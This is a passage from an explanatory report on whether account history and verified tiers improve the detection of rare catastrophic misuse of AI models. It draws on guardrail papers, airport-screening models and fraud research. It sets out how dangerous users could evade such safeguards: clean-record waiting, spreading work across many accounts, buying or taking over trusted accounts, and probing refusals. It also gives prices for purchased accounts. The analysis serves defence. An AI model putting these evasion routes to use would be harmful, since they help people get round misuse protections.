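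Planted test accounts provide an estimate of the true-positive rate, the other half of the likelihood ratio. Staff or contractors open accounts, behave as they think a dangerous user would, and check whether the safeguards flag them. If the safeguards catch 150 of 200 such accounts, the detection rate is 75%, plus or minus about six points. The provider can then divide its rule-of-three bound by this rate, which raises the bound for the verified users above from 3 to 4 in 10,000. But planted accounts can't show how many real dangerous users there are, and the measured detection rate applies only to people who behave like the testers.

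A measured detection rate can also become outdated when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies this problem in detectors that read a model's internal activity, whose thresholds stop working properly after an update. A provider that relies on such detectors would need to repeat its planted tests after each update.

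### Stating a range

If data can't determine the prior, experts have to estimate it. They could draw on past attacks, arrests and the skills an attack requires, and give a range with their reasons instead of a single number. They should never set a prior to zero, even for a trusted tier, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

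*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In its hypothetical deployment, precision varies more than tenfold as the base rate changes, while the detector's AUROC stays the same. The next table shows precision at different base rates for the classifier that flags 95% of dangerous users and 0.1% of innocent ones. The last column applies the earlier rule for weighing errors, counting a missed dangerous user as 10,000 times as bad as a false flag.

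| Assumed base rate | Dangerous users among 100 million | Chance that a flagged user is dangerous | Act on a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 1 in 10,500 | No, but only just |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 1,050 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 | Yes |

A more precise prior is valuable only where it would change a decision. The base rates span a factor of 1,000, but the decision changes only at the bottom of the range, so a provider deciding whether to withhold an answer may not need a more precise estimate. If the provider is instead deciding whether to ban the user, and requires at least a 50% chance that the user is dangerous, a single flag is insufficient in every row.

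The range should also cover how innocent users behave, since a population with more penetration testers produces more false flags. The hijacked-agent detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of harmless cases chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks.

### Adjustable and certified guardrails

Several research systems from 2026 offer controls that a provider could connect to a user-level prior. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that scores content from 0 to 100 and lets the operator choose a threshold. By default, content counts as unsafe from a score of 20 under a strict policy, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. Existing classifiers performed poorly when the policy changed. For example, Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 19.2% on user prompts between the strict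 and loose policies, even with a threshold tuned for each.

Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's scores calibrated, meaning that they follow a written severity scale and agree with existing safe and unsafe labels. A score of 80 means that the content is very harmful on that scale, not that the user has an 80% chance of being dangerous. Half of their benchmark is benign, so its results don't directly show how often flags would be correct in a population where almost everyone is innocent. To combine the score with a prior, a provider would first have to measure how much more often dangerous users produce each score than innocent users do.

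Other systems certify an upper limit on an error rate. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use a general-purpose model as the classifier and search for the best instructions to give it. They test candidate instructions on labelled attacks set aside for the purpose and calculate an upper confidence bound on the share of attacks each candidate misses. They keep only candidates whose bound is below a target, then choose the one that lets through the most harmless content.

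The target miss rates were 10%, 20% and 30%, each with 90% confidence, and the certified instructions met them on fresh test data. Meeting a strict target could mean blocking a lot of harmless content. In one test with a 10% target, the chosen instructions let through only 58% of it. The certificates were based on between 140 and 903 attacks. Certifying a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence would require about 230 attacks without a single miss. Public datasets can easily supply that many attacks, but it would be hard to collect that many from real would-be mass murderers.

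One advantage of this certificate for rare misuse is that the miss rate is a share of attacks, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. But the certificate doesn't guarantee any level of precision, and it assumes that future attacks come from the same source as the test attacks. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the mix of attacks or in the user population can invalidate it. *C-SafeGen* (2026), which certifies the safety of a model's output, relies on the related assumption of exchangeability, meaning that the test cases and future cases could swap places without changing the statistics.

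A certificate for all users doesn't automatically hold for each tier. To certify verified users separately, a provider would need examples of dangerous verified users, which it has failed to find. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) faces a milder version of this problem when it controls errors separately for different roles in an AI agent's tool calls. Rare roles, such as those involving credentials, had too few examples to certify individually at a 1% error budget, so the paper pools them with other high-risk roles. Its certificate doesn't extend to a new set of tools, although the method still performed fairly well there.

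*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) avoids assumptions about the population by trying to prove that a classifier catches everything within a defined region of harmful inputs. All three toxicity classifiers it examined failed, with at least one gap in every region tested. This kind of result can show that a gap exists, but not how likely a user is to find it.

People who look for gaps are the hardest case for any certificate based on a random sample. Jawad and colleagues simulated them by allowing an attacker up to 100 reworded attempts at each of 30 attacks. With instructions from one ordinary optimiser, 80% of the attacks had got through within 40 attempts. With instructions certified at the 10% target, 7% or less had got through after 100. This result is encouraging, but the certificate itself covers only single attempts by attackers who don't adapt.

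## What happens when dangerous users can choose how they appear?

The two-group example assumed that dangerous users stay in the riskier group, but they have an incentive to leave it. With the weak classifier, a dangerous user has a 10% chance of avoiding a flag inside that group and a 60% chance outside it. Innocent users would gain much less by leaving, because the classifier flags only 4.3% of them even inside the group.

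### Four routes

The simplest way to look safe is to keep a clean record. A prior based on past conduct can't distinguish a harmless user from one who is waiting to misuse the model, and someone who needs the model's help only once or twice loses little by behaving well until then.

A user can also spread their activity over many accounts, so that no single account shows the whole project. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes harmful workflows that a user assembles from individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

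A third route is to take over an account the provider already trusts, by stealing it, buying it or pressuring its owner. Finally, a dangerous person may pass the vetting because they have a real job and real credentials, or because they became dangerous after the provider approved them.

A clean record or a fresh account gets a dangerous user out of the riskier group. A stolen or vetted account may also get the user into a verified tier, where the safeguards are looser than for the general public.

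### When a prior becomes worse than none

Suppose the provider chose its thresholds when 50 of the 100 dangerous users were in the riskier group (1.72 for that group and 3.25 for everyone else). Some of those 50 then move to the other group, and the provider keeps the same thresholds. Innocent users stay where they are, so the provider still flags about 100,000 of them. The last column of the table shows the results if the provider instead learns the new split and resets both thresholds within the same false-flag budget. With a single threshold for everyone, the provider would catch 46 dangerous users in every row.

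| Dangerous users left in the riskier group (of 100) | Group's base rate relative to the population's | Caught with the old thresholds | Caught with reset thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 times | 65 | 65 |
| 25 | 25 times | 53 | 54 |
| 10 | 10 times | 45 | 48 |
| 1 | the same | 41 | 46 |

If only one dangerous user remains in the group, the provider catches about 41 of the 100, five fewer than if it had never used a prior. Compared with a single threshold, the old pair of thresholds catches about 44 more of every 100 dangerous users inside the group and about six fewer of every 100 outside it. The gains and losses therefore cancel when about 13 of the 100 dangerous users remain in the group, or about one inside for every seven outside.

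At the break-even point, the riskier group is still about 13 times as dangerous as the population, so the prior is still informative. It stops helping because the thresholds assume a lift of 50. A provider that knew the true split could reset the thresholds and would never do worse than with no prior. But it would have to learn the split from a few confirmed cases, which it could easily misread. If it stops catching dangerous users in the riskier group, it may conclude that its safeguards have deterred them, when they have moved to the less risky group.

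When dangerous users learn to evade the prior, the provider loses the most if its classifier is weak. If the share of dangerous users in the riskier group falls to 1%, a classifier with d = 2 catches about 6 of the 100 with the old thresholds, compared with 14 under a single threshold. The strong classifier (d = 4.7) catches 94 instead of 95. Weak classifiers also gain the most from an accurate prior.

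### Learning who gets searched

A user who wants to leave the riskier group on purpose has to find out what puts people in it, or at least whether they are in it. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued in *Carnival Booth* (2002) that keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent this. They studied CAPS, a system that US airports used to select passengers for extra screening. It compared data about each passenger with a secret profile and selected those with the highest scores, plus a few people at random. Passengers could tell when it had selected them, because guards questioned them or unpacked their bags.

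A terrorist group can exploit this without learning what the profile contains. It sends a member on an ordinary flight, carrying nothing illegal. If security selects that member for extra screening, the group tries another. When it finds someone who repeatedly gets through without extra screening, it sends that person on the attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it chooses all of them at random, each attacker has an 8% chance of being searched thoroughly, whatever the group has learned. If it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, a member the profile reliably overlooks has only a 2% chance.

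Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of armed attackers and a basic one 25%. Under these assumptions, random selection catches 29% of attackers overall, while the profile catches only 26% of attackers who are certain that it overlooks them. The profile beats random selection only if it picks out more than 6% of attackers, the share it would pick out by chance.

They then simulated 7,000 attacks for each setting they tried. Terrorists' risk scores followed a bell curve and averaged 20 points out of 100 higher than other passengers' for a moderately effective profile, and 50 points higher for a highly tuned one. The profile did worse than random selection when the group required four trial flights without extra screening before it attacked, and was useless when the group required six. The accuracy of the profile made little difference.

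The simulation measured only how often security caught the attacker whom the group finally sent. A better profile mainly increases the number of members the group has to try first. A rough calculation from the simulation's curves suggests that about seven members in ten would score low enough to get past the moderately effective profile, but only about one in six would get past the highly tuned one. A large organisation might have enough people to find one who gets past, but a lone attacker has only one score.

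The argument therefore holds only if the group has diverse members and the money and patience to test them. The profile must also stay the same between the trial flights and the attack, and flying unarmed must never get anyone arrested. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, pointed out that the argument also assumes an unlimited supply of members whose scores are independent, so the authorities never notice that the people they select know each other.

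Even when all of this holds, the profile lowers the catch rate by only three percentage points, because the basic search accounts for most of the catches. In the same model, a basic search that caught 40% of attackers instead of 25% would raise the catch rate under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett likewise found that improving the screening everyone undergoes helps more than improving the profile by the same amount. Under their rough estimates, raising the basic detection rate by five points helps as much as making the profile 17 points better at picking out terrorists. They also note that the profile selected six of the 19 hijackers on 11 September 2001. The extra search at the time did not look for box cutters, and all six boarded.

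For an AI provider, accounts take the place of group members. This makes testing easier, since one person can open several accounts without recruiting anyone. But the accounts have a common owner, so payment or device data may link them. Testing is also more incriminating than taking a flight, because a user who explores the limits with suspicious requests leaves a record of them. What the user can learn depends on how the provider applies the prior, since users can see a refusal but not their account's place in a review queue.

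### The price of a disguise

Whether a user bothers with any of this depends on what they would lose and gain by it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this comparison as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary incurs a loss for each feature of a message or account it changes. It looks for the set of changes with the smallest total loss that would make the classifier accept the item, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain from getting through.

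Their classifier was naive Bayes, which adds up the log of each feature's likelihood ratio and flags anything whose total exceeds a threshold. To avoid being flagged, the adversary has to lower the total by at least the excess. Suppose a user's total is 3 units above the threshold. Two weak signals add 2 units each and cost $10 each to change, while a strong identity signal adds 4 units and costs $500 to change. The user pays $20 to change both weak signals. If getting through is worth only $15 to them, they do nothing. A costly signal doesn't protect the system if the user can get below the threshold by changing cheaper ones.

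Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary classifier missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the classifier missed all 481. They then built a classifier that accounts for such disguises. For each message that looks innocent, it estimates how likely a spammer would be to produce that message by disguising one that looks more like spam. This classifier missed only 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. It did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary classifier.

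An AI provider would struggle to copy this success. The classifier was given the spammer's prices and gains, and it was trained on undisguised spam. Spam also made up a sixth of the messages, so disguised spam was a sizeable share of the messages it resembled. In the two-group example, if 49 dangerous users disguise themselves as ordinary ones, the base rate outside the riskier group rises only from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 1 million, so even a provider that anticipates the disguise perfectly has almost no reason to suspect any particular account.

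In the word-adding version of the spam experiment, the spammer and the filter kept adapting to each other over many rounds and never settled on fixed strategies. Words that made a message look innocent in one round lost their value in the next, so the spammer stopped using them, and then they became useful again.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies what rule to publish if everyone will read it and respond. Its model has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a classifier, and Contestant then decides whether to change their features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people by their original features.

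The paper's opening example is a school that uses the number of books at home to predict how well a child will do. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and that every family would buy up to 40 books to secure a place. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, families with 60 or more books will buy enough to reach it. If it publishes a cutoff of 140, only families that already had at least 100 will reach it. Raising the cutoff by the 40 books that families are willing to buy cancels out the gaming.

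This works for what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, where the price of a change depends only on the difference between a value for the starting point and a value for the destination:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

For such costs, they give an efficient method that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible rule, which is always a threshold on c₂. For general costs, even finding a rule close to the best is computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier when there was only a little gaming, even though the assumed costs were only roughly right.

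In the book example, families with 110 books have to buy another 30 that they don't need. Verification programmes for security professionals put a similar burden on honest firms, which must set themselves apart by collecting more certificates, references and background checks than dishonest applicants would fake.

The larger difficulty for catastrophic misuse is that a dangerous applicant may value access more than an honest one does. If some unsuitable families would buy 80 books, a cutoff of 140 admits any of them that start with 60, and raising the cutoff to keep them out would exclude suitable families first. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model to people who want different things from the classifier. It also criticises separable costs as unrealistic, because they imply that, for any two sets of features, switching from one to the other is free in at least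 one direction. That doesn't fit user accounts. If one user has a long history but no identity check, and another has a passport check but no long history, neither can get what the other has for free.

Hardt and colleagues reject keeping the classifier secret as a lasting solution because details leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions, which is how the terrorist group in *Carnival Booth* succeeds.

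### When detection encourages the behaviour

The adaptive users discussed so far only hide misuse they already intended. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) shows that a detector can also change how much of the unwanted behaviour people choose. In its mathematical model of detectors for text written by language models, a user decides how much of a text to leave to a language model and how much to edit the result. The detector penalises one attribute of the finished text, such as how often it contains words that language models overuse.

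They prove that a detector can lead some users to rely on the language model more. Suppose the overused words also make the text worse. Without a detector, editing them out isn't worth the effort, so the user limits the damage by writing most of the text personally. With a detector, the user has to edit anyway. If removing the few more overused words in each extra paragraph from the language model is then a smaller burden than the loss of quality would have been, the user delegates more.

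The theorem shows that such users can exist if the effort of editing varies in the right way, but not that they are common. It is about writing rather than misuse, but a similar incentive could affect dangerous users. Someone who has paid for a convincing account can use it for a second harmful project at little extra cost.

In the model, the attribute that a detector measures never rises when the detector is introduced, even for users who delegate more. A provider's flags could likewise become rarer while misuse stays the same or increases, so a falling number of flags is poor evidence that its safeguards work.

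### The limit on a trusted tier

Vetting can't lower a verified tier's base rate below the share of its accounts that dangerous people control through takeovers. If they control one account in 10,000, the tier's base rate is 100 times the population's rate of one in a million, even if everyone the provider vetted is harmless. That share depends on how often takeovers happen and how long they last. If dangerous people take over one verified account in 1,000 each year and keep each one for about five weeks, they control about one in 10,000 at any given time.

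A provider that overlooks this will set its threshold far too high. Suppose it believes that verified users are ten times safer than average, with a base rate of 1 in 10 million, and that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag. Under the earlier threshold rule, it should act only on likelihood ratios above 1,000. But if the true rate among verified users is 1 in 10,000, it should act on ratios above 1. With the weak classifier, a threshold of 1,000 catches 21% of the dangerous account holders, while a threshold of 1 catches 93%. The lower threshold would also flag 7% of innocent verified users, many of whom joined the tier to avoid such interruptions.

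A tier that attackers have entered can still be worth having. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011) models an airport scheme that gives vetted passengers a lighter search. It covers terrorists who pass the vetting, trusted passengers who later become terrorists, and terrorists who trick or force a trusted passenger into carrying a weapon. Because of this last danger, the modelled airport never cuts the search of trusted passengers by more than 75%. It spends everything it saves on searching everyone else, with diminishing returns.

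The table gives some of their results for 100 attempts by terrorists, 20 of which succeed when everyone gets the same search. Each figure assumes that the airport reduces screening for trusted passengers by the best possible amount.

| Share of terrorists who apply | Half of travellers apply; vetting stops 70% of terrorists | A tenth of travellers apply; vetting stops 70% | Half of travellers apply; vetting stops 90% |
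|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 13.3 | 20.0 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 19.6 | 20.0 | 13.3 |

If half of all travellers are in the scheme and vetting is good, the airport does better than with no scheme, even if every terrorist applies. If only a tenth of travellers apply, the benefit disappears when a quarter of the terrorists apply. These figures are optimistic, because an airport that doesn't know how many terrorists have applied may cut screening too far, which in some cases lets more attackers through than having no scheme.

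For an AI provider, a verified tier may free up part of its false-flag budget. Suppose 100,000 security professionals account for 30,000 of the 100,000 false flags in the invented population, and the provider uses the weak classifier with one threshold for everyone. It catches 42 of the 100 dangerous users. If it stops flagging the professionals, it can lower the threshold for everyone else until it again flags 100,000 innocent users, and it then catches 46. This gain disappears if nine of the dangerous users get into the tier. The tier would contain ten dangerous users if one in 10,000 verified accounts belonged to one.

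The comparison with airports understates one risk for AI providers. A trusted passenger boards the same plane as everyone else, but verified users of AI models often get help with dangerous work that the public versions don't provide. A dangerous user who gets into the verified tier could therefore do more harm than they could outside it.

### Does the cost put people off?

The analysis above counts only what users gain from manipulation. But manipulation also takes time and money and risks exposure, and many offenders don't bother. In the two-group example, about 37 of the 50 dangerous users in the riskier group would have to leave it before the old thresholds caught fewer people than using no prior. The provider therefore still benefits from the prior if more than a quarter of those users are too careless, poor or impatient to change how they appear.

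Martonosi and Barnett show that probing can backfire on an attacker who is afraid of failing. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only if the chance of success is at least 25%. The basic search stops 20% of attacks and the thorough one 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting this person for the thorough search. Without a trial flight, the chance of success is 41%, so the terrorist attacks. A trial flight has a 60% chance of revealing that the terrorist would get the thorough search, in which case the terrorist gives up. Otherwise the terrorist attacks, with an 80% chance of success. The trial flight therefore lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 41% to 32%.

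Deterrence can also increase the benefit of a small improvement in screening. In another of Martonosi and Barnett's examples, each terrorist group attacks only if its chance of success meets a minimum, and these minimums are spread evenly between 25% and 75%. If screening stops 35% of attacks, 80% of groups go ahead and the chance of a successful attack is 52%. If it stops 40%, only 70% of groups go ahead and the chance falls to 42%. This ten-point reduction is twice what the same improvement in screening would achieve if no group could be deterred. Martonosi and Barnett admit that these figures are little more than educated guesses, and that a terrorist who avoids planes may attack something else.

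The airport example depends on failure having serious consequences. An armed attacker who fails at a checkpoint goes to prison, but a user who fails to get an answer from a model may only see a refusal, or at worst lose an account. For a user with so little to lose, even a 15% chance of success is worth taking. The provider can change this only by imposing penalties that the user can't escape by opening a new account, such as a ban that follows the person or a report to the police.

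A monetary cost alone will deter some people but not others. In the example, leaving the riskier group raises a user's chance of escaping a flag by 50 percentage points, so leaving is worth up to half of what the user hopes to gain. A fraudster who expects to make $200 would pay up to $100, so a price of $150 would deter them. No realistic account price would deter someone who wants to kill thousands of people, and many accounts are cheap anyway. The risk of being identified is a more promising deterrent because it grows with each attempt. If each attempt to get a trusted account carried a 10% chance of identifying the user, someone who needed five accounts would face a 41% chance of being identified.

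The kind of help a user needs matters for the same reason. In its threat model for biology, OpenAI assumes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. The company therefore worries less about one answer getting past one layer of defence, and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction". Using a prior to make each step harder gives a developer many opportunities to hinder such an attacker, but few to hinder someone who needs a single exploit.

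Counting people rather than harm can also make deterrence look more effective than it is. Suppose that ten of the 100 dangerous users are highly capable and account for 90% of the potential harm, and that half of them start in the riskier group. Those five move to the less risky group, while the other 45 dangerous users in the riskier group stay. With the weak classifier and the old thresholds, the provider catches 63 of the 100 dangerous users, compared with 46 without a prior. But its harm-weighted recall, the share of potential harm that it catches, is 43%, compared with 46% under a single threshold, because all ten highly capable users are now in the less risky group, where they are slightly harder to catch than they would be without the prior.

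## What have fraud and intrusion detection learned about scoring users?

Banks and corporate security teams have long judged an event partly by the record of the person behind it. Banks also have a steady supply of confirmed offenders to learn from, which AI providers lack. In banks' tests, adding a user's history often improves detection considerably. But some of the costliest frauds work because the bank trusts users with a good history.

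### What a customer's history adds

A $900 payment for electronics may be routine for one cardholder and suspicious for another. Fraud systems therefore combine the details of each payment with summaries of the card's recent use, such as the amount spent in the past 24 hours in the same country or type of shop. Usually one model scores all of this together, whereas the examples so far have treated the user's history as a separate prior. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (Lucas, Portier and colleagues, 2019) credits the standard version of these summaries to Whitrow and colleagues, who found in 2008 that using them increased the number of frauds detected by 28%.

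Summaries such as daily totals lose the order of events, which can help reveal fraud because a thief often tests a stolen card with small purchases before emptying the account. To capture that order, Lucas and colleagues trained eight hidden Markov models, which estimate how probable a sequence is, on Belgian card payments from spring 2015. Four learned from cards and payment terminals with no fraud in their history, and four from those with at least one fraud. The models then scored new payments on how well they fitted normal behaviour and how closely they resembled past fraud. The second kind of score should reduce false alarms, because many unusual payments look nothing like fraud. The scores improved detection online and in shops, although 20% to 40% of payments had too little history for the models to score.

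An AI provider could learn what normal use looks like from its ordinary traffic, but it would need examples of confirmed dangerous users to learn what dangerous use looks like.

Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, isolated the effect of history more directly. They gave language models payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and asked for a risk level from 1 to 5, where 4 or higher meant blocking the payment. The models saw either the current payment alone or the current payment along with the user's recent payments and a summary of any bursts of activity. The table compares both conditions with CatBoost, a conventional model built from decision trees. Precision and recall are given as differences in percentage points because Coinbase's disclosure rules kept the absolute figures private.

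| Model | What it saw | Payments blocked | Precision compared with CatBoost | Recall compared with CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Current payment | 10.3% | −18.5 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Payment and history | 8.6% | −11.8 | +2.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | Current payment | 9.7% | −19.2 | −7.1 |
| Opus 4.5 | Payment and history | 5.1% | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Current payment | 2.2% | −8.0 | −21.6 |
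| Sonnet 4.6 | Payment and history | 6.0% | −0.9 | +5.0 |

The Opus rows are the clearest evidence that history helps. With history, Opus blocked about half as many payments and still caught more fraud. Sonnet's recall rose much more, but partly because it blocked nearly three times as many payments.

CatBoost also received users' histories, as running totals, but it fell further behind Sonnet as those histories grew longer. Among payments with at least three earlier ones on record, Sonnet's precision was 21 points higher. Tan and colleagues suspect that CatBoost had learned to treat people with long histories as generally safe, whereas Sonnet compared each payment with the ones before it. A long history can serve as a reputation, which makes the system more lenient, or as a baseline, which helps it detect a change. AI providers could use account history either way, but the two uses can have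 opposite effects on the same user's risk score. If someone with a three-year-old account suddenly asks about pathogen cultivation, their reputation would lower the score and the sharp departure from their baseline would raise it.

More than a third of the payments had no earlier payment on record, so neither use was possible. History also did little to help catch the high-value frauds, which mattered most. Sonnet with history caught 38 points more than CatBoost in a coordinated burst of 206 small frauds, but 16 points fewer among 55 high-value frauds. It overtook CatBoost on the high-value frauds, by 11 points, only after a second component had studied confirmed mistakes and added rules that passed a statistical check. The test assumed that the true outcome of each payment would be known about two weeks later. The high-value results are more relevant to an AI provider worried about a few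 very harmful users, but the provider mostly won't get the feedback that the improvement depended on.

The Coinbase sample also has a much higher fraud rate (5%) than real traffic, because it includes every confirmed fraud from the period but only a fraction of the legitimate payments. Every model in the table would therefore have lower precision in live use.

Later events can help detect fraud as much as earlier ones. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) with summaries of past spending scored 0.219. Adding the card's four previous payments raised this to 0.230, and adding the next two raised it to 0.258. A neural network that reads the sequence in both directions reached 0.403 with the same seven payments. AI providers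 can likewise return to an ambiguous request once they have seen what the user asked next. This helps them decide whether to ban the user, but it comes too late to change the model's answer to that request.

Large payment companies now combine history and the current event in a single model. *TREASURE* (2025) describes one from Visa that uses both consumers' behaviour and signals from the payment network, such as response codes. It outperformed the company's existing system by 111% at detecting abnormal behaviour, but that figure is for the whole model and doesn't show how much of the gain came from history.

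None of this makes fraud detectors accurate enough for targets as rare as dangerous AI users. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) reports on a model that has a fixed budget of false positives, like the provider in the two-group example. It caught 1,141 of 4,064 frauds and wrongly flagged 190 of about 114,000 legitimate transactions, so the likelihood ratio of a flag was about 170. Its precision was 86%, partly because 3.4% of the transactions were fraudulent. With the same detection and false positive rates but a base rate of one in a million, a flagged user would have about a 1 in 5,900 chance of being dangerous, and the system would miss 72% of dangerous users.

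The same work tested a way to catch fraud rings by matching the exact fingerprints of known frauds. When institutions shared these fingerprints and each fraud was confirmed one day after it happened, the share of ring fraud caught rose by 6.7 percentage points, but total catches fell by about 1.5%. AI providers could similarly share the payment and device details of banned users. This would help against someone who switches providers after a ban, but not against someone whom no provider has caught.

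### Frauds that depend on a good record

Bust-out fraud is one of several ways criminals exploit a lender's trust, and in this case the borrower earns that trust first. Someone opens a credit card with a low limit, pays the bill on time for a year or two, and accepts each limit increase. They may use that record to open several more cards. Then they spend up to every limit within a few days and disappear. The honest period costs the fraudster very little, because they can keep or sell the goods they paid for.

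Until the last few days, nothing in the record distinguishes this person from a good customer. A system that gives users more leeway for a good history is therefore most lenient when the fraud begins. If the system instead compares new activity with the user's past behavior, it will detect the sudden spending, but it has to act before the money is gone. The equivalent AI user spends a year asking about homework and recipes, then asks for the one harmful answer they wanted. That question would stand out from the user's history, but so would many innocent ones, such as those from a nurse who has just started a virology degree.

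An invented example shows how much a provider can infer from a clean record when some dangerous users are patient. Suppose there are 100 dangerous users and about 100 million innocent ones. Of the dangerous users, 80 are careless, and only 10% of those get through a year without a flag. The other 20 behave perfectly all year while they wait until they are ready. Among innocent users, 95% get through the year without a flag. The group with clean records then contains 28 dangerous users and about 95 million innocent ones, a base rate of roughly 1 in 3.4 million. The provider would be right to consider this group safer than the population as a whole. But 20 of the 28 are patient users, for whom a clean year is no evidence of safety.

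In synthetic identity fraud, the fraudster fabricates the identity too. They combine a real identifying number, often one belonging to a child or someone else who won't check their credit file, with an invented name and date of birth. A lender may reject the first application, but the application can still create a credit file for the invented person. The fraudster builds up that file, for instance by getting an accomplice with good credit to add the invented person to a card account, and often finishes with a bust-out. Checking the applicant against the credit file doesn't establish that the person is real, because the file is based on the same invented details.

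This type of fraud also corrupts the data that lenders learn from. No cardholder sees a strange charge and complains, so the lender may record the loss as an ordinary unpaid debt. The lender then trains its model on data that labels the fraudster as an honest customer who ran out of money. This is another form of the selective labelling described earlier, and it could make a verified tier's record look better than it is.

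In an account takeover, the thief steals a password or tricks a customer into handing over a login code, and so gets a real person's good record without having to build one. The account's reputation is useless for detecting the thief because the victim earned it. A baseline works better than it does against the other two frauds, because the thief doesn't know the victim's habits and usually wants to do something the victim never did. The bank can also contact the real customer, who will say that the payment wasn't theirs. An AI provider could do the same when a verified security firm's account starts behaving oddly, so of the three frauds, takeover is the one whose defenses carry over most easily from banking. Contacting the owner fails if they sold the account willingly and confirm whatever the buyer does.

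### What a clean account costs

Most people who want a good record can buy an account that has one. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought 121,027 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was $0.04 an account, and sellers delivered 70% of orders within a day.

Many sellers advertised "pre-aged" accounts. These were attractive because defences would disable a new account on weak signs of abuse but required much stronger signs for an older one, to avoid hurting legitimate users. Account age was a prior that moved the threshold for disabling an account, and sellers could supply the safer-looking value. Thomas and colleagues bought accounts from one seller that had a median age of 323 days and cost only about $0.04 each. Other differences between sellers could hide a small premium for age, but a seller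 who registers accounts in bulk can age them by waiting to sell them.

Checks at registration had a clearer effect on prices. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 without one. Facebook accounts were offered at about $0.10 each without phone verification and $0.45 to $1.50 with it, although the study could not test whether those offers were genuine. Network addresses were a weak obstacle, since sellers registered 79% of the purchased accounts from unique addresses. The researchers estimated that the largest seller had about 22,000 addresses available on a single day, based on how few addresses from the first half of a day's batch reappeared in the second half.

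These are old prices for a different product. The University of Cambridge index that supplied the earlier national prices also tracks prices by platform. In the year to July 2025, the global average for a phone verification was $0.10 on X, $0.11 on LinkedIn and $0.12 on Amazon, but $0.89 on Telegram and $1.02 on WhatsApp. When the Cambridge team tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, largely because platforms can recognise virtual numbers more easily than physical SIM cards. If a buyer pays the US average of $0.26 per attempt, with no refund for failures, a working account costs about $1.24 from the first vendor and $0.29 from the second.

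That is the price of a blank account, and one with a convincing record costs more. Keeping five AI accounts in harmless use for a year would cost $1,200, assuming a $20 monthly subscription. A person who needs five accounts for a single project could afford that, but a spammer who needs 10,000 couldn't afford to do the same for each one.

Buying accounts is also risky. After Thomas and colleagues received the accounts they had bought, somebody else logged in to 10% of them, and sellers resold 6% of them to other customers. A spammer can tolerate this, but someone planning a serious crime may be much more worried that the seller can still read the account.

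The study also suggests that AI providers could obtain labelled examples without waiting for harm, by buying accounts on their own services and searching for others like them. Thomas and colleagues used the accounts they had bought to learn the patterns in sellers' account names and registrations, then searched a year of Twitter registrations and found several million suspected matches. Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts that these sellers had registered, and 90% of the accounts bought immediately afterwards were already suspended on delivery. An AI provider using this method would learn which accounts came from a seller, but not what the buyers wanted. Many buyers may only be trying to get round a regional restriction or pay less.

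### When attackers change only their words

The strongest recent result in favour of account history comes from social media. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) trained one classifier on what accounts wrote and another on account features, including age, follower count, profile completeness and name structure. The data were 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. On held-out accounts, the content classifier had an AUROC of 0.842 and the account-based one 0.981.

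Katyal then disguised the bots' content in two ways. The milder method, editing their tweets to match the numbers of links, hashtags and mentions in human tweets, lowered the content classifier's AUROC to 0.785. The harsher method, replacing the bots' content measurements with values drawn from human accounts, lowered it to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The account-based classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.981 throughout.

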